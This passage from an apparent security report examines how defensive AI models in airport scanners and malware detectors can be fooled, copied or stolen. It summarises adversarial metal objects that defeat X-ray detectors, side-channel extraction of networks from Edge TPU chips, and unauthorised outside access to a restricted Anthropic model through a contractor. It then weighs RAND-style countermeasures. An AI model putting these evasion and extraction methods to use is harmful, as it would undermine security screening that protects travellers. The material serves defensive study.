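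Owning the scanner also let the team study the operator's console. In about one person-month, the researchers wrote a replacement program that looked identical but displayed a harmless stored picture whenever it detected a signal worn by the attacker. Someone would have to install this program on the console, but the team picked the cabinet's lock in under ten seconds, and the console did not check whether its software was genuine. The researchers could not use the console to take over the board that controlled the X-ray tube, partly because the board's program was so small and simple.

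The team told Rapiscan and the Department of Homeland Security about its findings before publishing. It withheld a few details so that nobody could follow the paper to defeat a scanner without having one to test on. The scanner dated from about 2006, and the airport versions had newer hardware and software, so some of the results may not apply to them.

TSA later wanted software rather than a person to examine the pictures, mainly to protect passengers' privacy. Rapiscan could not deliver it by Congress's deadline, and TSA decided to remove 174 of the machines, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *TSA ends contract with producer of body scanners*. Such software marks suspicious areas on an outline of a body. Mowery and colleagues point out that malicious software on the scanner could suppress the marks, so an attacker with that access would not need to evade the detector.

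### Baggage scanners and a Chinese part

Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle also used eBay to buy a Rapiscan 522B, which scans carry-on bags. Dark Reading's *TSA Carry-On Baggage Scanners Easy To Hack* (2014) reports that the scanner ran Windows 98 and stored users' passwords in plain text, and that the researchers could get past the login screen. They were most worried about a training feature that inserts pictures of guns and knives into images of real bags to test whether the operator notices. Someone who took control of it could change what the operator saw.

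The pictures also form a labelled collection of threats as the scanner shows them, so a copy might help an attacker train a proxy model. None of the accounts reports anyone doing this.

Rios blamed the operator more than the manufacturer, saying that TSA "had no device cybersecurity policy". In a reply quoted by FileHippo, TSA said that its version of the software was not for sale, that it used its own image libraries, and that it removed the software before retiring a machine. If so, Rios and McCorkle had a commercial edition, and buying a retired TSA scanner would not have given them the agency's version. These measures would not protect other organisations that use the commercial edition.

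Later that year, *Pulling Back The Curtain On Airport Security* (Rios, 2014) listed the responses to a wider set of findings. One response was that the software "cannot be hacked or fooled". Rios's slide gives no source for this, but Tom's Guide's *Airport X-Ray Scanners Are Vulnerable to Hackers* attributes it to TSA. Rios had also found built-in accounts in a device that checks luggage for traces of explosives. If every unit has the same built-in account, a technician who learns the password for one unit can probably use it on all of them, even after leaving the company.

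In a separate dispute over where Rapiscan's parts came from, TSA cancelled an order for 550 of the company's newer baggage scanners in late 2013. Dark Reading describes the part at issue as a Chinese-made light bulb and says that TSA systems cannot contain foreign parts. Rapiscan's parent company told the trade publication Defense Daily that the part was an X-ray generator from a Shanghai manufacturer and that the problem was using it without TSA's prior approval. TSA cited only a violation of contractual requirements, according to another Defense Daily report.

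Nextgov's *Congress Grills TSA on Chinese-Made Luggage Scanner Parts* (2013) reports that a House committee then asked about 250 scanners already in airports, because of allegations that their Chinese parts could be used for spying or sabotage. None of these reports describes anyone finding a tampered part. An X-ray generator produces the beam and would not normally store detection software, so an attacker is unlikely to find a model there.

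### Defeating X-ray detectors with public data

Baggage scanners now automate more of the detection. When TSA (2021) ordered more than 300 new checkpoint scanners, it said they used "sophisticated algorithms" to find explosives in three-dimensional images, but did not say whether the algorithms used machine learning. Researchers have built many machine-learning detectors for X-ray images and published large image datasets for training them.

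*X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used two of these collections, OPIXray and HiXray, to attack such detectors. The team designed small metal objects that make a detector miss or mislabel a prohibited item in the same bag. OPIXray contains 8,885 synthesised images with five types of blade. HiXray contains 45,364 images from airport scanners, with labels for 102,928 items such as batteries, liquids and lighters. The team trained four detectors on each collection: the general object detectors SSD and Faster R-CNN, and DOAM and LIM, which are designed for X-ray images.

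The results are given as mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the items and raises fewer false alarms. The table shows the scores on OPIXray when the team added the objects to the images digitally.

| Target detector | No attack | Objects designed on another detector | Objects designed on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72 | 27–46 | 19 |
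| Faster R-CNN | 65 | 28–30 | 23 |
| DOAM | 74 | 39–55 | 23 |
| LIM | 73 | 39–54 | 22 |

On average, objects designed on a different detector did about two thirds as much damage as objects designed on the target, and the ratio for HiXray is nearly the same. The ratio was higher in RAND's experiment, so keeping the detector secret helped somewhat more here. However, the detectors still scored only 39 on average when attackers designed the objects on a different one.

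The attacker in this test had a large advantage because the proxy and the target were trained on the same images. In another test, the training images differed. Objects designed on a DOAM detector trained on HiXray lowered the score of a DOAM detector trained on OPIXray to 29, compared with 23 for objects designed using OPIXray. Different training data therefore gave little protection, though both detectors had the same architecture. An airport that used its own images and an unusual architecture might be better protected than either test suggests.

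The hackers who took the Perceptics pictures had to break into a company to get images from a real checkpoint, whereas anyone can download HiXray. Public data was not enough, though, because scanner makers keep their imaging process confidential. The team therefore used a commercial scanner to measure how different materials appear in an image.

### Printed objects in a real scanner

The team then printed in metal 16 objects it had designed using DOAM, packed them in boxes with ordinary belongings and collected 80 images from a commercial scanner of a type used at stations and airports.

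| Detector | No attack | Objects in the computed position | Objects slightly moved or turned | Objects in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91 | 33 | 51 | 76 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 25 | 57 | 76 |
| LIM | 96 | 29 | 51 | 77 |

These objects worked much better than RAND's printed patches did against a drone, perhaps because a bag is always at about the same distance from the scanner. But the contents of a bag move when people carry it, so an attacker could not rely on getting the lowest scores.

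Liu and colleagues made the images with a commercial scanner but could not use its maker's detector, which is a trade secret. They instead tested detectors that they had trained themselves, on images from the same model of scanner. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the test when it describes the target as a commercial inspection system. Nobody has reported how the maker's detector would have performed.

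The score also exaggerates the danger by counting a folding knife labelled as a utility knife as an error, although either label would probably lead to a search. The team made another version of the attack to hide items completely. It lowered DOAM's score only to 39, instead of 23, but the detector missed 1,632 items instead of 1,274. A human inspector may still notice an item that the detector misses, and the researchers advised the airport they contacted to keep its inspectors.

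An SSD detector trained on similar attacks scored 53 under attack, compared with 19 for the ordinary version, and did no worse on unaltered images. As with PDFrate, this training may not protect against other kinds of attack. The team told two scanner companies about its results and released its code. Manufacturers can use the code to test their detectors, but it also saves attackers work.

### Getting a model out of a device

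Many devices run the model themselves, including cameras that recognise faces or vehicles without sending the video to a server. Whoever has the device may be able to copy the model from its storage. Mowery and colleagues searched the Secure 1000 scanner's drive and recovered pictures from test scans that were not fully deleted during manufacturing. If a scanner keeps its model on an unencrypted drive, a buyer can copy the model in the same way.

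Attackers can also use debugging ports, the circuit-board connectors that engineers use to load software and inspect a device's memory while it is running. If the manufacturer leaves these ports working in the finished product, anyone who opens the case has the same access.

Even if the manufacturer closes both routes, an attacker can still measure the chip's power use and radio emissions. These side channels vary with the calculation the chip is doing, so the attacker can use them to infer what it is computing. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* dates the first such attacks to the 1990s, when researchers used them on smartcards.

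*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip that runs neural networks on small devices. The researchers recorded the chip's radio emissions while it ran a network, then compared them with the emissions of layers whose design they knew. This revealed the network's architecture, including the type and settings of each layer, but not its weights.

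The team tested 18 published networks for tasks such as recognising objects and people's poses. On average, it recovered 99.91% of a network's design correctly, and it made no errors in 14 of the networks. The typical error was small, such as reading a layer's 965 units as 963. The average slightly overstates the accuracy because the researchers assumed that the attacker would correctly guess some of the connections between non-adjacent layers.

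The attack took about three hours per layer. A network with 28 layers would therefore take three and a half days, and the largest in the test, with 242 layers, about a month. It also required a lot of access:

- The attacker had to have the device in hand while it was running, and the researchers removed its fan and heat sink to get a sensitive probe close to the chip.
- The attacker had to know which software the device used to run its models.
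- The attacker had to be able to run other models on the same device for comparison.

The researchers used a development board, which lets its owner load any model. A finished security camera probably would not allow this, though an attacker might be able to make the comparisons on a separate board with the same chip. They did not report an attack on a security product.

An attacker who knows the architecture knows what kind of proxy to train, and may be able to identify a public network that the maker started from. Researchers have recovered weights from other chips. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks on small NVIDIA processors and on an AMD-Xilinx design that uses encryption. The attack on the encrypted design seems to have recovered only part of the model, since the group's earlier paper describes an attack on this type of chip as recovering the weights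 of the first two layers.

*No TPU Left Behind* also proposes a defence that works on chips already in use. The owner trains several versions of each layer, all about equally accurate, and the device picks among them at random each time it processes an input. The emissions then vary too much for an attacker to link them easily to one set of weights. In its strongest form, the defence reduced leakage below the usual detection limit for most of a network and changed accuracy by less than 1%. Each added version makes the model larger and slower, and the defence is not designed to hide the architecture.

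An attacker who takes measurements from a camera's chip may also learn what the camera is filming. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an attack on the Edge TPU that recovers a network's inputs, which in a security device could include faces.

### From the component maker to the surplus auction

Many parties handle a scanner before and after an airport uses it. The table lists the main points at which its model or related material could leak.

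| Stage | What someone there could obtain or change | Related case | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | The design of the device, or a chip that processes the model | Rapiscan's unapproved X-ray generator | Parts list and approval |
| Software updates | Each new version of the model | The altered Trivy scanner, in ordinary software | Encrypted and signed updates |
| Maintenance | Stored images and a running device | Perceptics in Texas | Supervision and logging |
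| Resale and disposal | The whole device, with its manuals | Secure 1000 and 522B | Erasure or destruction of storage |

None of these accounts documents a defensive model leaking from a compromised manufacturer. The Perceptics hack comes closest, but no one has reported that the hackers took a model.

A manufacturer can encrypt the stored model and keep the key in a protected chip, so that someone who removes the drive from a discarded scanner cannot read the model. Encryption protects the model much less when someone has a complete working machine, as with Cylance's antivirus product. Encrypting each update separately for each device would also stop a technician from reading the model in a copied update file, but the manufacturer would have to manage many keys.

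A device with verified start-up checks the manufacturer's digital signature on its software and refuses to run anything altered. This check would have made it much harder to install the replacement program on the Secure 1000's console, but it does not stop anyone from copying the original software. It also depends on the manufacturer protecting its signing key, because a thief could use the key to sign altered updates that every device would accept.

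A parts list tells the buyer which components and software a device contains and who made them. The Rapiscan dispute shows that such a list is not enough on its own. According to Defense Daily, the company had mentioned the new X-ray generator in its proposal but did not obtain the approval the contract required. A buyer therefore needs someone to compare the list with the approved design and open some of the delivered machines to check that the list is accurate.

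Supervising maintenance is difficult when the staff on site know less than the technician. Rios said TSA's operators had no expertise in recognising a compromised device. An escort can at least make sure that the technician uses only approved drives and leaves behind any replaced part that contains storage. Individual accounts for technicians, with passwords that expire after the visit, would remove the need for permanent built-in logins, but the manufacturer would then need another way into a machine when its login system fails.

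When disposing of a scanner, the owner should erase the encryption keys or destroy the drives, and leave the maintenance manuals out of the sale. This costs little compared with the price of a scanner, although erasing it lowers its resale value if the buyer can't get the software again from the manufacturer. Every owner has to take these steps. Courthouses and prisons were still using the Secure 1000 when Mowery and colleagues published their study, and one careless sale by any of them could put a complete machine on the market.

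The researchers doubted that stricter rules on who may buy such scanners would keep out a determined attacker. At least one other Secure 1000 was on sale on eBay for months after they bought theirs. A maker can limit the damage by giving its most sensitive customers a model that uses different features or training data from its commercial edition. TSA similarly said it had its own version of the software.

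Some governments also exclude particular manufacturers. In the United States, section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying, for security purposes, video surveillance equipment made by the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua, or other brands' systems that use it as an essential component. Such a ban addresses the risk that a manufacturer or its government would misuse its access. It would not have prevented the Perceptics breach or the sale of the Secure 1000, because Perceptics and the maker of the Secure 1000 were both permitted suppliers. It can also leave an agency with fewer and more expensive products to choose from.

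## RAND's security levels for weights, data and know-how

A scanner maker can encrypt its models, vet its technicians and check its suppliers' parts, but how much protection it needs depends on the attacker. Someone who buys an old scanner at auction has far fewer resources than a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes a scale that matches five classes of attacker with five levels of security.

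RAND wrote its security levels for developers of the largest language models. These developers mainly fear that a thief will run the stolen model and use it to cause harm, whereas someone who steals a malware detector wants to learn what it misses. Makers of defensive models should therefore check how well the levels fit their situation before relying on them.

### Five attackers, five levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget | Examples of what the level adds |
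|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Encrypted weights, a record of who opened them |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | A few central copies, limits on what users can copy out |
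| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone |

The insiders at level 3 have much less money and expertise than the criminal groups, but they already have access.

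RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 routes to a model's weights, from unpatched software and exposed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Clearview AI's open sign-up page would count as an incorrect configuration, and the traveller images on Perceptics' server as an additional, less secure copy. The experts judged how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an average technology company. Each security level is tied to a class of attacker, and RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level where that class could use the route the defence blocks. Eight of the 38 routes seemed feasible only for state attackers, so a vendor that doesn't expect state attackers can give those routes low priority.

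RAND's security levels are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND doesn't describe any trial in which a ten-person team attacked a company at level 3. It offers its lists of security measures as a rough guide, not a standard.

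RAND's scale fits some defensive models badly. RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model once it is public, and an antivirus model such as Cylance's is nearly public because anyone who buys the product gets a copy. Its maker can still use the levels to protect what it keeps, such as training data, models on its own servers and unreleased versions.

### How long it takes to copy a model

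One of RAND's examples for level 3 is a server on which researchers can run any code they like, but which sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher an allowance of 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. The time t needed to copy a model of size S at a rate r is

t = S / r

At 400 kilobytes an hour, a 100-megabyte malware detector takes 100,000 / 400 = 250 hours to transfer, or just over ten days. A 1-terabyte language model is 10,000 times as large, so it takes 10,000 times as long.

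| Limit on outgoing data | 100-megabyte malware detector | 1-terabyte language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary connection, 1 gigabit per second | 0.8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 10 days | 285 years |
| One researcher's allowance, 1 gigabyte a month | Within the first month's allowance | 83 years |
| Fifty researchers' allowances combined | Within the first month's allowance | 20 months |

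The hackers in Perceptics' network had access for almost three months, more than enough time to copy the malware detector at the slow rate. Copying a model the size of Cylance's, about 7 megabytes, would take about 18 hours.

The last row shows that the allowances are looser than they look, even for the large model. RAND suggests keeping total output below about 1% of the size of the weights each year, which is 10 gigabytes here, but fifty full allowances come to 600 gigabytes a year. A thief can also round each weight to 4 bits and still have a model that works fairly well. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, rounding cuts the time 50 accounts need to copy the weights from 20 months to five. RAND therefore advises owners to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its real size.

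An output limit tight enough to protect the small model would interfere with its use. A yearly limit of 1 per cent of a 100-megabyte model is 1 megabyte, or 114 bytes an hour. At one byte per verdict, the detector could give about 2,700 verdicts a day. A mail filter that serves millions of people would use up a year's allowance very quickly.

RAND warns that limits on output may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need protection. Defensive models are usually small already, so another of RAND's level 3 options suits them better. Under that option, nobody can run their own code next to the weights, and the server returns only the model's answer. An attacker would then have to train a copy from the answers, which takes many queries.

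Limits on outgoing data also protect training data poorly, because even part of a dataset is useful. A thief could extract a thousand labelled baggage images of 100 kilobytes each in ten days, the same time it would take to extract the malware detector. By contrast, RAND considers it unclear whether 1% of a model's weights would be useful to a thief.

### Know-how that fits in a sentence

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to run. It kept the five classes of attacker and defined five matching levels for know-how, to be added to those for weights. An organisation can choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

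Their list has 44 attack routes, of which 38 come from the earlier work. The six new ones are:

- drawing information out of someone in conversation
- learning it from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives away secrets

An idea may take only a few sentences to explain, so it can be revealed in conversation, unlike a terabyte of weights. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an insight as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which is central to current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

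The server in the copying example would not prevent this. It could send out 400 kilobytes an hour, which is about 65,000 words of plain text, or roughly a short novel. The entire invented mail filter, with its three features, three weights and threshold, fits on one line. Skylight's attack on Cylance depended on knowing the name of one game. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are concerned with know-how that advances AI. A vendor's thresholds or list of exceptions do not quite fit that description, but they can leak through the same channels.

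The main defence for know-how is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information their work requires. At level 2, this is an informal habit. Level 3 adds formal compartments, labelled documents, controls on screen capture and a ban on using personal devices for research. Level 4 adds soundproof rooms and separate encryption for each compartment. Level 5 bans remote work on the know-how, and staff may face travel restrictions and live on site.

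Compartments are awkward for a security vendor because someone who investigates a false alarm may need to see the features, the score and the exceptions together, which the vendor would most want to keep apart. The vendor could give full access to a few investigators and log what they open. It would also have to restrict its AI coding assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with broad access to code can reveal one team's secrets to another.

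The experts RAND consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, wrong settings, former employees and compromised software suppliers. Only 20 experts took part, but their judgement agrees with the Clearview case. Vendors should fix these basic weaknesses long before considering measures such as soundproofing.

### What the main measures stop

Reducing the number of copies gives an intruder fewer places to look. At level 2, RAND keeps weights off laptops. At level 3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places and limits who can reach them:

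- at most 100 people may run their own code on a server with limited output
- at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network
- at most 20 may make full copies

Some of RAND's experts wanted limits in the low tens of people, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or impractical. A small antivirus firm might meet all but the last of these limits without removing anyone's access, so it should grant access according to what each job requires.

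Monitoring outgoing traffic helps catch bulk copying. Copying a small model may not produce an unusual volume of traffic, so the system should also recognise the model file and raise an alarm when an unfamiliar account opens it. Encrypting or splitting the file can prevent the system from recognising it, but doesn't prevent the alarm when the account first opens it. RAND also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that no employee has reason to open, though many of its experts thought decoys ineffective.

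Staff vetting is meant to stop people who join in order to steal, or whose circumstances later make them likely to steal. Level 3 includes background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. Colleagues may notice warning signs that a background check would miss. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Vetting is less effective against deception, because an intelligence officer can pose as an investor or campaigner whose aims the employee shares, and an honest employee may then hand over information without realising who wants it. Contractors need the same checks, and the controls on copying that Perceptics lacked.

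Requiring two people to approve a change stops one dishonest employee, or an intruder using one stolen account, from rewriting the code that protects the weights. An intruder with two stolen accounts could propose the change from one and approve it from the other overnight. Level 4 therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours so that others can see and block the change. A vendor can exempt its detection rules from the delay, since an urgent malware update does not usually need to change who can read the weights. The vendor also has to protect the build pipeline, or altered software could bypass the approval.

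### Encrypted processing in protected hardware

Ordinary encryption does not protect weights while a computer is running the model. Confidential computing keeps them in a protected area of the processor and encrypts what that area writes to memory, so even the operating system can't read the weights. Before the owner sends any secrets, the processor can provide signed proof of which program is running in the protected area.

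RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing, which runs the model inside a protected area of the hardware, was the next strategic step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, though, it was not ready for routine use on the graphics processors that run large models. RAND set three conditions: the hardware must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must never leave the protected area, and the program inside must output nothing except the model's answers. RAND noted that the versions for graphics processors did not meet the first condition.

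In 2025, a team from universities in Belgium and Britain published Battering RAM, an attack on Intel and AMD processors that used a device costing about $50, fitted between the processor and its memory. Another team, including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published TEE.fail the same year, which worked with newer memory and cost under $1,000. The TEE.fail team could forge the proof of which program was running, and this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel and AMD say they did not design their processors' security features to stop attacks of this kind.

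Both attacks require physical access to the machine. Confidential computing is therefore still useful against a remote intruder or another customer of the same cloud provider, if guards and locks keep attackers away from the hardware. It protects an endpoint product much less, because the attacker may own the computer. It also does not stop anyone from sending queries and learning from the answers.

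### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, news outlets reported that a group of outsiders was using Claude Mythos Preview, a language model for cybersecurity work that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. According to Fortune (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used this person's access and guessed the model's location with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the access to the day Anthropic announced the programme for selected users.

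Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks.

Neither account says that anyone copied the weights. A person who can use a model on its owner's servers can send it questions and keep the answers, but the owner can record the questions, refuse some of them and end the person's access. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately and indefinitely, remove its restrictions and compute gradients to design attacks on it. If the reports are right, Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the route through the vendor, but it could not stop the group from using a stolen copy that way.

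RAND's level 3 rule against giving outside services access to the weights would not have prevented this, because the vendor only needed to use the model. RAND's rule that suppliers must be as secure as the organisation itself is more relevant. The role of the Mercor material also shows that a leak containing no model can help someone find one later.

AI developers disclose little about which of RAND's levels they meet. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4, but adds that nobody has stated this publicly. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had begun limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that held them. It aimed these measures mainly at non-state attackers.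 A company that uses one of these developers' models for cyber defence would need an independent assessment to know which level its supplier meets.

### Official guidance and law

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies published joint guidance on AI data security. They advise owners to encrypt data, restrict access according to its sensitivity, record where it came from and delete it securely. These steps would have helped with the old images that Perceptics kept. The guidance focuses mostly on tampered data and, unlike RAND, does not grade security measures by the kind of attacker they are meant to stop.

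The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) covers data, models, applications and infrastructure. It notes that different teams often train, adjust and deploy a model, and it counts the storage between these stages as part of the supply chain. It recommends strict limits on access, fixed versions of outside code, and digital signatures on saved models. Signatures reveal changes to a model but not copying. The paper also recommends recording which system functions a model normally calls and raising an alarm if the model unexpectedly tries to open files or use the network, which may help more against theft.

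Unlike these two documents, the European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and "confidentiality attacks", a term the Act does not define. The article has no equivalent of RAND's levels, so a maker still has to work out which attackers to prepare for.

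These duties have not started yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as many used to identify people or control borders, and the later date applies to AI built into certain regulated products. An ordinary malware detector or mail filter is probably not high-risk.

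### After a suspected theft

RAND's first report concentrates on preventing theft and leaves to others most of the planning for what to do after a model is stolen. It does recommend having a qualified team on call at all hours at security level 2 and above, and telling law enforcement about a severe breach even when it is only suspected.

The maker first has to find out what was taken. Storage logs can show which version an account opened, and network records can show whether enough data left the server to include that version. If only 5 megabytes left, the thief can't have the whole 100-megabyte detector, but may well have its settings and list of exceptions. Where records are missing, the maker should assume that the thief copied everything within reach, as Canada's privacy commissioner did with the licence-plate images.

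It should revoke all credentials together, without waiting for that answer, because the Trivy attackers got back in with credentials the team had missed. Investigators should first save the logs and a copy of the affected machines, because cleaning up can destroy evidence.

The maker can move the threshold or add a second check within hours, but this causes more false alarms or slower verdicts. Replacing the model takes longer. The maker can retrain with different features and new data, or use a spare model if it has kept one. It can test the replacement by designing attacks on the old model and counting how many also fool the new one, and retraining has achieved little if most of them do.

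Customers need a warning early enough to act on it, for example by blocking unapproved programs, adding a second scanner or having people check more bags. Other criminals could also learn from a public warning that a stolen model may be for sale, so the maker may prefer to tell customers privately at first. But if the maker waits until every fact is certain, customers can be exposed for weeks or learn of the breach from the news, as CBP did. The maker can avoid this by sending a short notice of what it knows, what it only suspects and when it will report again.

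### The cost of the top levels

Most security vendors could not afford RAND's higher levels. Level 3 requires a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger, which is about a quarter of a 100-person firm. Level 4 may require changes to how data centres are built. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible with the products then available.

RAND's security levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker, but RAND does not say which level an organisation should choose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the first two levels ordinary good practice that adds little burden. They compare level 3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. They expect organisations to need help from national security agencies to reach levels 4 and 5, and advise those that may need such protection to start early on buildings and staff vetting, which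 can take years.

This is a reasonable answer for a vendor whose likely attackers are criminals. It is less helpful to a small firm whose scanner guards government offices, because the firm may face state attackers without a state's budget. Its customers could pay for stronger protection or run the model in their own secure buildings. The firm could also rely less on secrecy, which made only a small difference in RAND's 2022 experiment. If the same is roughly true for a scanner's detector, the firm would probably gain more by spending on a second detector that uses different evidence than on raising the first to level 4.
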